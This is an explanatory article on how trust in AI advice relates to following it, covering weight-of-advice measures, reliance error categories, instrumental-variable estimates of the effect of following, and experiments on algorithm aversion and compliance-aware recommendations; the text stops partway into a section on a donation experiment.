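# Trust in AI advice: what changes when people are offered it and when they follow it

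## What it means to trust, be offered and follow AI advice

Research on trust in AI advice examines how people respond when a computer system suggests what they should believe or do. It draws on older studies of automation in aircraft, ships and factories, and on psychological experiments about advice between people. More recently, it has turned to the chatbots that people consult about health, money, work and relationships. Much of the debate is about whether users trust these systems too much or too little, which is a separate question from whether their trust affects what happens to them.

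Suppose a woman who has had a headache for four days asks a chatbot whether she should see a doctor, and reads a reply advising her to see one within the week. She has now received advice, unlike a neighbour with the same headache and no chatbot. She may or may not trust the chatbot, and may or may not follow its advice by going. Later she may be better off, say because the doctor finds high blood pressure, or worse off, say because she lost a day's pay to learn that nothing was wrong.

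One of these doesn't always lead to the next. She may think poorly of chatbots but still go to the surgery, since a visit is little trouble. She may believe the whole reply but stay at home because the surgery has no appointments available. If her husband had already booked a visit, she may do what the reply advises without being influenced by it. The advice can affect her even if she ignores it, by making her worry and sleep badly or by teaching her which symptoms to watch for.

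Trust, in this vocabulary, is a person's belief that the adviser is competent and well meant. A person can hold it without acting on it. Lee and See write in *Trust in automation*, a review that much later work starts from, that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". They borrowed a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Any of these steps can fail. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on, which is roughly the position of the woman who cannot get an appointment.

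Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention than to a belief. Their account of what trust rests on is still useful when trust is defined more narrowly as a belief. People judge an adviser's ability, its benevolence towards them, and its integrity, meaning that it keeps to principles they accept. Ability is specific to a domain, so confidence in a chatbot's knowledge of headaches need not extend to its knowledge of marriages. Some philosophers argue that it is a mistake to talk of trusting a machine, because a machine cannot betray anyone. This objection matters less for measurement than it seems to, because a user can believe that a chatbot means well whether or not it can have intentions.

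Following advice means doing what it recommends, whether or not one would have done it anyway. Reliance is the extent to which advice changes what a person does, compared with what they would have done without it. The woman whose husband had already booked the visit follows the advice but does not rely on it. An observer can see directly whether she followed the advice, but measuring her reliance means comparing what she did with what she would have done had she never asked, which nobody saw. Many papers use "reliance" more loosely, for any acceptance of advice, so readers have to check which sense a paper uses.

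### The judge-adviser experiment

Laboratory studies usually make that comparison with the judge-adviser system, which psychologists developed to study advice between people and AI researchers have since adopted. The "judge" is the participant, who makes the decision, and the "adviser" is a person or a machine. The judge gives a first answer, sees the advice, then gives a final answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI system's prediction with a plain-language explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted, as a check that they had read it. Finally, they made their prediction and rated their confidence again.

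Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the standard formula:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A weight of 0 means that the judge kept the first answer, and a weight of 1 means that the judge adopted the advice entirely. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of a participant who guesses that the flight from Paris to Amsterdam is 400 km, sees advice of 500 km, and gives a final answer of 450 km. The weight is (450 − 400) / (500 − 400), or 0.5, because the participant moved half the distance from the first guess to the advice.

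If the advice had also been 400 km, the denominator would be zero and the weight undefined. *Belief Revision and Delusions* notes that a judge who then answers 400 km might be sticking to the first answer or following the advice, and the two look the same. Researchers therefore drop such cases. Very small gaps between the first answer and the advice are also a problem. With advice of 401 km, a judge who ends at 404 km gets a weight of 4, which is almost useless as a measure of the advice's influence. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes gaps below five units from its weight-of-advice measure.

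Some judges overshoot the advice or move away from it, which puts their weight above 1 or below 0. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, followed common practice and reset such weights to the nearer of 0 or 1. Other papers, such as *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, put absolute values into the formula, which removes the direction of the move. In the Paris example, a judge who reacts against the advice and drops to 350 km has a weight of −0.5 under the plain formula but +0.5 with absolute values, the same as a judge who went halfway towards the advice.

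An average weight can also mislead. If a participant keeps their first answer on 70% of trials and fully adopts the advice on the other 30%, the mean is 0.3, which looks like steady compromise even though they never compromised. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) use this example in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* to argue for looking at the whole distribution. They also call the shift towards the advice a measure of trust, but in the terms used here it measures reliance.

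The formula also doesn't measure everything that advice can do. A judge who sees advice close to her own estimate may keep that estimate but become more confident in it. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) treats this as a second way of using advice and measures confidence as well as the estimate. This could matter a good deal for the woman with the headache, since a person who is surer that she needs a doctor may be less likely to cancel.

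The design depends on the first answer showing what the person would have done without advice, but some people would change their minds on a second look anyway. The judge also has to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, while many people open a chatbot because they have no answer yet. Showing the advice together with the question is closer to ordinary use, but it leaves no first answer to compare, so the experimenter needs a separate group who decide without advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on when people accept AI advice, and participants gave a first answer in 20 of them.

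### Errors in taking advice

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice when one's own judgement was right, or could have been. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice when one's own judgement is wrong. Both terms describe behaviour rather than feelings, so a user can have complete confidence in a chatbot and still make neither error on a given question.

When the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, a judge-adviser trial can end in eight ways. Raees and Papangelis set out three ways of labelling these endings, and the table adapts their scheme to show two. The traditional view is based only on the advice and the final answer. The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, also includes the first answer. The dominance view, which the table leaves out, comes from Cabitza and colleagues and sorts the endings by whether the technology's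 influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. The columns on following and changing apply to a choice between two options.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Follows advice? | Changes answer? | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | yes | no | over-reliance | no label |
| wrong | wrong | right | no | yes | appropriate reliance | no label |
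| wrong | right | wrong | no | no | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | yes | yes | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | yes | yes | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance |
| right | wrong | right | no | no | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | no | yes | under-reliance | no label |
| right | right | right | yes | no | appropriate reliance | no label |

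The top row shows why the first answer matters. The person was wrong before receiving wrong advice and stayed wrong, so the advice may have changed nothing, although the traditional view counts this as over-reliance. Here, it counts as over-reliance only if the person could have reached the right answer unaided, which is impossible to tell from a single trial. In the bottom row, the person agreed with correct advice but may not have needed it.

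The table helps distinguish several common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions in which the final answer matches the advice, so it measures following. The switch fraction is the share in which people change their answer after seeing advice, which is closer to measuring reliance. Neither accounts for whether the advice was correct, but Schemmer and colleagues' two measures do. Relative AI reliance is the share of trials in which people switched to the advice, counting only trials where they began wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they kept their own answer, counting only trials where they began right and the advice was wrong. Someone who accepts all advice scores perfectly on the first of these two measures and zero on the second.

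Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system does not flag, whereas over-reliance is an act. The bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it. For example, the woman follows a reply advising her to wait, although the leaflet in her medicine box lists her symptom as a reason to call a doctor. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not mention it. For example, the reply covers only dehydration and screen time, and the woman never thinks of the new tablets she started last week. The table has no row for omissions because they involve no advice to accept or refuse. To study them, an experimenter needs a task in which the system sometimes fails to flag a real problem.

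Algorithm aversion is rejecting advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Researchers call the opposite preference algorithm appreciation. The comparison with a person is essential because someone who rejects an algorithm's advice may reject advice from any source. To isolate aversion, an experimenter can give different people the same advice and tell some that it came from a person and others that it came from a machine. Aversion leads to under-reliance when the advice is right and the person's own judgement is wrong, but it protects people when the algorithm is wrong.

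All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answer, as somebody does for flight distances. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a chatbot's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and that choices about how to live have no clear benchmark. The headache example is somewhere in between. A doctor could judge whether the reply was sensible given what the woman typed. The findings of the later visit are weaker evidence, because patients who are rightly advised to get checked often turn out to be healthy.

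### From flag to order

AI output also varies in how strongly it directs the reader. A descriptive flag reports a fact or risk without saying what to do: "A headache that lasts several days can have a cause that needs treatment." A prescriptive recommendation names an action but leaves the person free to refuse: "See a doctor this week." An order presents the action as binding, whether or not there is a penalty for refusing. A private user's chatbot is seldom in a position to issue an order, but an employer's sick-leave system might be, for example with the message "Attend a medical check before you return to work."

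Even a flag without a recommendation is not neutral. *Owning Decisions* warns that descriptive systems can still be biased towards certain goals and values. Someone has to decide which risks to flag and how large they must be. A system that flags every one-in-a-thousand danger will send many more people to the doctor than one that flags only the likely ones, even if neither makes a recommendation.

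Advice is a recommendation if the user may decline it, however forcefully it is worded. This includes software phrases that Lee and See mention, such as "You should definitely do this" and "Perhaps you should do this". Obeying an order is not necessarily a sign of trust, because, as Mayer and colleagues observe, control mechanisms or a lack of alternatives can produce cooperation without it. If an employee attends the medical check to keep her pay, her attendance doesn't show what she thinks of the system.

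Judge-adviser experiments don't fit this scale neatly. They count any information from another person or an algorithm as advice, even if the adviser does not argue for it. An estimate such as "500 km" doesn't recommend an action, so the weight a person gives it may be a poor predictor of whether they would book an appointment because a chatbot recommended one.

### What each kind of evidence can measure

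Questionnaires measure attitudes. Wang and Du, for example, asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "the quality of the advice is really high". They left out the adviser's intentions, so their scale covers competence but not goodwill, the other half of trust as defined here. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues note that researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly assume that people who express trust will act on the advice, while those who measure only behaviour may wrongly assume that people who act on advice trust its source. They cite two experiments that set out to measure trust, one by counting how often people went along with the machine's prediction and the other by using a survey scale.

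Laboratory experiments measure choices. Because experimenters control the advice, they can tell whether it changed an answer and whether the new answer was better. The consequences usually end with the session, and guessing a distance in a lab has lower stakes than making a medical diagnosis.

Measuring later outcomes, such as health or savings after some weeks, requires follow-up and a comparison group, since most headaches, for example, go away by themselves. A randomised trial can provide both by giving a randomly chosen group access to an AI adviser and the others no access. The effect of the offer is the average difference in outcomes between the two groups, including people who never opened the chatbot and people who read its reply but ignored it. The effect of following is the difference that the advised action makes to people who take it only because they were advised to. Estimating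 this effect requires further assumptions about how the offer works.

Field studies use records from systems that people consult for real decisions, sometimes with real consequences. But unless chance or an accident of timing decided who got the advice, the people who followed it may differ from those who did not in ways that also affect their outcomes. For example, someone who books a doctor's appointment when a chatbot recommends it may also look after her health in other ways.

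Surveys reach many ordinary users and can cover attitudes and past actions together. But they capture only the actions people remember and are willing to report, and respondents can only guess what they would have done without the advice. Case reports show that a particular sequence of events is possible, sometimes in detail that no experiment records, but not how common it is. Counts of these reports are hard to interpret. Ibrahim and colleagues draw on the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported incidents involving AI systems, where a rising number of entries could come from wider use, more diligent reporting or more over-reliance.

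## Separating the effect of an offer from the effect of following it

Comparing people who followed a piece of advice with people who did not mixes the effect of following it with the effect of motivation, because motivated people are more likely both to follow advice and to improve without it. Suppose a chatbot advises people to set up an automatic transfer into a savings account every payday, and those who do so are much more likely to have £500 saved after six months. The advice may have helped them. But they are probably also more likely to keep a budget, have money left at the end of the month and badly want to save, so many of them would probably have reached £500 anyway.

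Comparing people who follow advice with people who don't can also make helpful advice look harmful. People who see a doctor because a chatbot urged them to may be sicker than people who ignore the same advice, and so may be in worse health a month later even if the visit helped. Adjusting for age or income helps only to the extent that these account for the initial difference in health.

### Deriving the effect of following

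Choosing at random who gets access to the advice avoids this problem. In a hypothetical trial, 2,000 people want to save £500, and a computer randomly gives 1,000 of them the chatbot. Of those 1,000, 60% set up the transfer and 34% reach the goal. Of the other 1,000, 40% set up the transfer without any advice and 30% reach the goal. The effect of the offer is the difference in outcomes, 34 − 30 = 4 percentage points.

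We can estimate the effect of following the advice by considering what each person would do with and without it. Some people would set up the transfer either way, some never would, and some would only if advised. Because the chatbot was assigned at random, both groups contain roughly the same mix of these people. If the chatbot affects savings only through the transfer, people who would act the same either way should reach the goal equally often in both groups. The whole difference of 4 points must then come from the people who set up the transfer only because of the advice. They make up 60 − 40 = 20% of each group, or 200 people. An extra 40 of them reached the goal, so following the advice raised their chance of reaching it by 20 percentage points.

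effect of following = effect of the offer / rise in uptake = 4 / 20 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points

The table shows one set of numbers that fits the example.

| What people would do | Number in each group | Reach the goal with the offer | Reach the goal without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the transfer either way | 400 | 184 (46%) | 184 (46%) |
| Set it up only if advised | 200 | 80 (40%) | 40 (20%) |
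| Never set it up | 400 | 76 (19%) | 76 (19%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 340 (34%) | 300 (30%) |

A researcher who looked only at the people with the chatbot would see that 264 of the 600 followers (44%) reached the goal, compared with 76 of the 400 others (19%). That 25-point gap is close to the true figure of 20 only by luck. If the transfer did nothing, the 200 persuaded people would reach the goal 20% of the time in either group, and followers would still be ahead by 18 points.

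The formula depends on assumptions that the economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist set out in the 1990s, partly with the statistician Donald Rubin. They were studying instrumental variables, which change whether people take an action but don't otherwise affect the outcome. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) treats an algorithm's recommendation as such a variable. Under the assumptions, the offer has to be random, at least among people who are otherwise alike. It has to affect the outcome only through the advised action. And it must not discourage anyone from that action, as it would if someone about to set up a transfer decided against it because a machine recommended it.

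The estimate can be misleading if the chatbot puts even a few people off the transfer. Suppose it persuades 25% of people and puts off 5%, so uptake rises by 20 percentage points. If the transfer is worth 20 points to those persuaded and 40 points to those put off, the offer adds an average of 0.25 × 20 − 0.05 × 40 = 3 points. The formula then gives 3 / 0.20 = 15 points, which is lower than the effect on either group.

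Even when all the assumptions hold, the result applies only to people whose behavior the advice changed. It doesn't show what the transfer would do for the 400 who refused, who may have done so because they had nothing to spare. If advice barely changes uptake, the formula divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies any chance difference between the groups.

### A hospital trial

In a trial at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, reported in *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which outpatients received a link to a medical chatbot after booking an appointment, on average about a day before the visit. Patients who were offered the chatbot used it before 17.1% of visits. The offer lowered the share of visits ending in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from around 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from around 23%.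 Allowing for the low uptake, the researchers estimated that using the chatbot lowered the share with a prescription by 27 points and raised the share with a test by 16.

These larger figures estimate the effect of using the chatbot, not of following its advice. The chatbot gave different patients different advice, and a doctor still decided what to prescribe. The calculation is still a fairly reliable estimate of the effect of use. Patients without the link couldn't open the chatbot, so the offer could not have put anyone off using it, and receiving the link without clicking it is unlikely to have changed a patient's prescription. The users were younger than the other patients and more often male and employed, so the 27 points may not apply to patients who ignored the link.

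The effect of a particular piece of advice, such as advice to ask for a test, would be much harder to work out from this trial. Chen and colleagues also surveyed patients after their visits, and about 90% of those without access to the chatbot said they intended to comply fully with the doctor's advice, compared with 84.5% of those with access. Patients with access were also slightly less satisfied. Only 13% of patients answered, so these differences are uncertain. But if the chatbot changed how patients saw their doctors as well as what they asked for, either change could explain a later difference in health.

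In a UK trial of personal advice, described in a later section, a large majority of users followed what a chatbot told them. Such a share includes people who would have done the same thing anyway, so it can't show alone how many people acted because of the advice.

### When the conversation has effects of its own

The assumption that the offer works only through the advised action is easiest to defend when the offer is something like a voucher, which does little for a person who throws it away. But a conversation can comfort, inform or unsettle people even if they reject the advice. One person might decide against the automatic transfer but learn from the chatbot that she is paying for two subscriptions she had forgotten, and save £500 by cancelling them. Another might read how much people his age are supposed to have saved, get discouraged and give up. In experiments covered in the next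 section, some people who rejected advice ended up less confident in their own answers.

Advice can also affect people who would have taken the action anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that the assumption fails if a recommendation changes how someone carries out a decision, or changes effort, timing or anything else a yes-or-no record leaves out. Someone who was going to transfer £50 a month might transfer £100 after talking to the chatbot, but the trial would record the same action either way.

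Even a small side effect of the offer can cause a large error, because the formula divides it by the rise in uptake too. If the conversation itself adds 1 point to everyone's chance of reaching £500, whatever they do about the transfer, the formula overstates the effect of following by 1 / 0.20 = 5 points. If the conversation adds 4 points, it accounts for the whole effect of the offer and the transfer has no effect, although the formula still gives 20. If the conversation discourages people and takes away 2 points, the true effect of the transfer is 30 points. The four percentages from the trial are consistent with all of these cases.

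Even without this assumption, the effect of the offer is a fair estimate of what giving people the chatbot does, by whatever route. A trial could get closer to the effect of the action by giving the comparison group a chatbot that discusses savings but never recommends a transfer, because both groups would then get much of the same comfort and information.

### When adopting the AI's answer improves accuracy

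Trust comes into this because it may change how readily people adopt what an AI system tells them. Whether that is good for them depends on who is more often right. Let h be the probability that a person is right unaided, a the probability that the AI is right, and r the probability that the person adopts the AI's answer, whether or not it is correct. The person ends up with the AI's answer a share r of the time and with their own the rest of the time, so

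final accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × h = h + r(a − h)

If a person who is right 60% of the time adopts half the answers of an AI that is right 80% of the time, their accuracy rises to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 70%. If the AI is right only 40% of the time, their accuracy falls to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%. If they trust the AI more and adopt every answer, their accuracy is 80% in the first case and 40% in the second. More trust helps if it leads the person to adopt more of the AI's answers and the AI is more accurate than they are on the question at hand. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time would help this person but hurt a specialist who is right 90% of the time.

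Most people are not quite so indiscriminate. They may spot some of the bad advice, or know when they are out of their depth. Advice can only change accuracy when exactly one of the two is right, so the formula becomes

final accuracy = h + (share of questions where only the AI is right × adoption rate there) − (share where only the person is right × adoption rate there)

The first adoption rate corresponds to the previous section's relative AI reliance, and 1 minus the second to relative self-reliance.

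The weak AI is right 40% of the time. If its mistakes are independent of the person's, only the AI is right on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of questions, and only the person is right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If the person adopts 80% of the AI's answers in the first case and 20% in the second, accuracy is 0.6 + 0.128 − 0.072 = 65.6%. So a discerning person can gain from an adviser who is less accurate than they are. With the strong AI, the same adoption rates give 83.2%, better than either alone. If the rates are swapped, so that the person adopts 20% of the strong AI's answers when only the AI is right and 80% when only the person is right, accuracy drops to 56.8%, below the 60% they would get with no advice.

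A general increase in trust that raises both adoption rates by the same amount still changes accuracy by that amount times (a − h). If both rates rose by 10 points, the accuracy of the discerning user of the weak AI would fall from 65.6% to 63.6%. A wider gap between the rates would help, but a friendlier tone, for instance, could easily raise both rates without widening the gap.

The result also depends on the assumption that the person's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated. If the strong AI were right on every question the person gets right, plus another 20%, adopting its answers could never do harm. In practice, both may get hard questions wrong, so the advice makes a difference in fewer cases. The formula also counts every mistake equally, although missing a serious illness is much worse than making a needless visit.

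### Compliance as a set of potential decisions

McLaughlin and Spiess express the same idea in terms of causal inference. For a decision between two options, such as whether to hire someone, they consider what a person would choose if an algorithm recommended hiring, if it recommended not hiring, and if it gave no recommendation. They sort the eight possible patterns of choices into four types. People who ignore the algorithm make the same choice in all three cases. People who comply choose whichever option it recommends, and people who defy it choose the opposite. The last type, which they call change, covers people who abandon their original choice when they receive a recommendation, whichever option it favours.

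They then assume that a recommendation can only move people towards the recommended option, which rules out defiance. Each decision then depends only on what the person would choose without a recommendation and whether they would comply with one. A recommendation makes a difference only when the person complies and would otherwise have chosen differently, so its value depends on how the recommended action affects those people. Running could be good for most people, for example, but advice to take it up could still do harm if it persuaded only those with bad knees.

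The model splits the result of any advice into what would happen if everyone followed it and the gain or loss from people not following it. Departing from the advice can improve the result, because people sometimes have information that the algorithm lacks. The gain or loss also depends on the algorithm's overall pattern of recommendations. People may largely ignore a chatbot that tells everyone to see a doctor, so a compliance rate measured with one chatbot may not hold for another.

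To test this, McLaughlin and Spiess asked 1,083 online participants to make hiring decisions about 25 imaginary applicants each. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Every engineering applicant was a good hire, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Perfect use of either piece of information alone would lead to the right decision 76% of the time.

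The "predictive" algorithm recommended the decision it would have made by itself. The "complementary" algorithm left engineers out of its calculations, on the grounds that participants already knew to hire them. This changed its advice for just one of the five personality types, from hire to don't hire. Two "triage" versions gave no recommendation for some types.

| Algorithm | Correct decisions | Decisions against its recommendation |
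|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Triage | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary triage | 80.1% | 28.2% |

Participants went against the complementary algorithm more often than the predictive one and still made better decisions, largely because they overrode it for engineers. A high rate of following advice is therefore a poor sign that the advice is useful. But the conditions were favourable. Participants could look at a chart of the whole applicant pool, the instructions stated exactly what information the algorithm lacked, and those who failed an initial comprehension test couldn't take part. People who ask a chatbot about a headache or a marriage seldom know so clearly what information it lacks.

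Outside the laboratory, a designer may know which mistakes people make without advice but not how they would respond to it. McLaughlin and Spiess derive a cautious rule for this situation, based on how much more likely people are to comply when they would otherwise be wrong than when they would be right. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious and people are equally likely to comply in either case, the algorithm should recommend against their usual choice only where that choice is wrong at least half the time, and otherwise make no recommendation. If people are three times as likely to comply when they would otherwise be wrong, the threshold falls to a quarter.

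### When going against advice is costly

People can also follow advice more closely without believing in it more. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model someone who minds a mistake more if they made it against a recommendation. Their example is a judge who releases a defendant despite an algorithm's warning and is blamed when the defendant reoffends. But they also derive the effect from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, which ordinary users share.

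Suppose that a needless visit to the doctor would be 1 unit of trouble for the woman with the headache, and that staying at home with a serious illness would be 9. She does best to go if the chance of serious illness is above 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. Now suppose that the chatbot recommends a visit, and that she would feel an extra 10 units of regret if she stayed at home against its advice and turned out to be ill. Her threshold drops to 1 / (1 + 9 + 10) = 5%. If she thinks the chance is 7% after taking into account whatever she learned from the chatbot, she will go, although without the extra regret the visit wouldn't be worth it.

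The same effect can also keep her at home. If the chatbot recommends waiting, a needless visit against its advice might cause her 1 extra unit of embarrassment. Her threshold for going would then rise to (1 + 1) / (1 + 9 + 1), or about 18%, so she would stay at home with a 15% chance of serious illness, even though she ought to go.

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, when people more strongly dislike being wrong after going against advice, they follow it at least as often as before, but their decisions get no better and often get worse because they stop using their own knowledge. In some settings, giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should give the recommendation that people are less likely to follow when they shouldn't, and should sometimes give no advice when its prediction is uncertain. The best recommendation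 can differ from the decision the algorithm would make on its own.

Judges may be blamed for their decisions, but defendants go to jail, so it makes sense to leave a judge's discomfort out of the measure of a good decision. The woman with the headache bears both the regret and the other consequences of her decision. If her regret counts as a real harm, going to the doctor at 7% may be reasonable for her, even though it leads to more needless visits.

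### Advice for people who follow only part of it

If people will follow only some advice, perhaps the adviser should plan for that. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study someone who at each step takes the advised action with a fixed probability, the adherence level, and otherwise does what they usually do. The adherence level is the r of the accuracy formula. They find that for a series of unrelated decisions, it changes how much the advice achieves but not which advice is best. The same holds in the accuracy formula, where a more accurate AI gives a better result at any r above zero.

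The effect of following advice is harder to measure when one decision leads to another. Suppose a chatbot advises someone with credit card debt to pay it off with a cheap loan and then stop using the cards. Someone who takes the loan but goes back to using the cards ends up with two debts, and would have been better off ignoring the chatbot. A trial that recorded only whether people took out the loan might make following the advice look harmful, even though the full plan would have helped.

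Grand-Clément and Pauphilet construct an example in which the advice leads a person into unfamiliar situations where their habits work badly. In one version, always following the advice is worth 0.55, ignoring it is worth 0.50, and following it with a 50% chance at each step is worth 0.275. The person has to follow the advice at least 95% of the time to avoid doing worse than they would without it. In another example, the advice and the person's habits make up for each other's faults, so following the advice some of the time does better than always following it or always ignoring it. This can't happen if either the advice or the person's habits are already the best possible plan.

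Their solution is to take the adherence level into account when choosing the advice. If the adviser knows that level and the person's habits, the result is never worse than the habits alone, because the adviser can always recommend what the person already does. In a simulation of machine maintenance, where the operator's habit was never to make repairs, advice designed for perfect adherence lost up to 13% of the achievable return, but lost nothing when the adherence level was above 88%.

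A fixed adherence level is a strong simplification, since some advice is easier to follow. In *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, McLaughlin and Sinchaisri let compliance depend on what the algorithm recommends, and show that recommending the second-best action can then work better than recommending the best one. Suppose a strict diet is worth 10 to someone, a mild diet 8 and their present habits 2. If they would follow the strict diet with probability 30% and the mild one with probability 70%, and otherwise keep their present habits, recommending the strict diet is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 on average, while recommending the mild one is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2.

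The harm from non-compliance can also be measured at each step. The loss at a step is the value of following the best plan from there on, minus the value of doing what the person actually did and then returning to the best plan. These losses add up to the total shortfall. The loss is small when the options are about equally good or the person would have chosen well anyway, so an adviser might save its efforts for moments when the options differ widely and the person's habits are poor, where the loss is large.

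McLaughlin and Sinchaisri apply this to a game in which 490 participants planned charging stops for an electric car. The best and worst choices differed by 87 minutes of game time at the start of the route, but by only 6 minutes in one position near the end. Participants made near-optimal choices 82% of the time with precise advice, such as how far to charge the battery, and 51% of the time with broad advice about which stretches of road to charge for. After the advice stopped, those who had received broad advice did better on a familiar route, making near-optimal choices 68% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had received precise advice. The paper calls all four percentages compliance, but the last two measure what people had learned, because they no longer had advice to follow.

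Some of the game's other results are hard to reconcile. The paper reports a median shortfall of 18 minutes per round with precise advice, but elsewhere a gap from optimal play of 223 minutes, the same figure as for people who had no advice.

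## Experiments on whether trust predicts following

Trust in an AI adviser can improve or worsen people's decisions only if it changes how often they adopt the adviser's answers. In early experiments, researchers studied whether people preferred advice from an algorithm or from a person. They did not directly test whether trust changed how often people followed the advice, and mostly assumed that someone who preferred a person would also use the algorithm less.

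### Aversion, appreciation and one's own first answer

The dispute began with *Algorithm aversion* (2015), in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants tie their pay to the forecasts of either a statistical model or a person. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the person. Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), where people moved their estimates further towards advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

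The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because Dietvorst and colleagues measured which forecaster people chose after seeing the algorithm fail, while Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved their estimates towards the advice of an algorithm they had never seen fail. Later experiments also found that the reaction varies. Germann and Merkle (2023), in *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, let people choose between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm and found no aversion. Participants pursued higher returns, and when the algorithm made mistakes, they did not lose confidence in it any faster than in the human manager.

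A preference for one kind of adviser may not predict behaviour well, which is a more serious problem for both camps. In two studies, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023, *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*) found that people's preference did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

People also tend to give too much weight to their own first answer, whoever advises them. If two independent estimates are equally accurate, the best a person can do is average them, which is a weight of advice of 0.5, and a better adviser deserves more than that. Most people give advice less weight than they should. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes recent research that also found people made less use of good advice than they could have. This habit leaves less room for trust to make a difference, because a person who barely changes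 her answer for any adviser will barely change it for one she trusts.

### Paid investment experiments

The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes measured preference, trust and the use of advice in the same experiments. SecurityLab's *Ненавидите нейросети?* (2026), a Russian news report on their article in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, describes three experiments with more than 1,250 people in all. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or an AI system, and most chose a person. They then studied some investments and decided how much to put in. After seeing a recommendation from a human or AI adviser picked at random, they could change the amount. They won or lost real money depending on the result.

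In all three experiments, AI advice influenced people about as much as human advice did. In one experiment, the less people trusted AI, the more they preferred a human adviser, but low trust did not make them less responsive to the AI's recommendations. Musso and Kappes think people can dislike the technology for reasons that have little to do with a particular recommendation, and still use that recommendation if it looks useful.

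The conference poster *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) gives more detail on two experiments, probably the first two of the three. In one, 138 people played 32 rounds of an investment game, and in the other, 578 people played 26 rounds. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), with 50 for indifference. The average in the smaller experiment was 56.78, so the aversion to AI advisers was mild to begin with. The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no difference between human and AI advisers. The larger experiment replicated these results.

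People with strong preferences, however, did give more weight to the kind of adviser they preferred. An average over everyone can hide this. Suppose half of a group strongly prefers human advisers and gives human advice a weight of 0.50 and AI advice 0.36, while the other half has the opposite preference and weights. Both kinds of adviser get an average weight of 0.43, even though everyone's preference affects how they weight advice.

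Musso's later *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (2024) covers two experiments with 716 people, and its abstract suggests that preference and the use of advice are independent. That seems too strong, since the same abstract reports the exception for strong preferences. The preference question may instead be a poor measure, because it asks people to compare two advisers, while in the game they meet one at a time and only have to decide whether the recommendation is good. In the larger experiment, people's stated intention to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better than their preference did, which fits the older model in which attitudes affect behaviour through intentions.

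Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's recommendations were profitable, so their results don't show whether participants were right to follow them. A person who distrusted the AI but followed it anyway may have gained or lost.

### A donation experiment with live advisers

Musso and Kappes's participants slightly preferred human advisers. In an experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people trusted the AI far more than the human advisers, but this didn't change their behaviour either.

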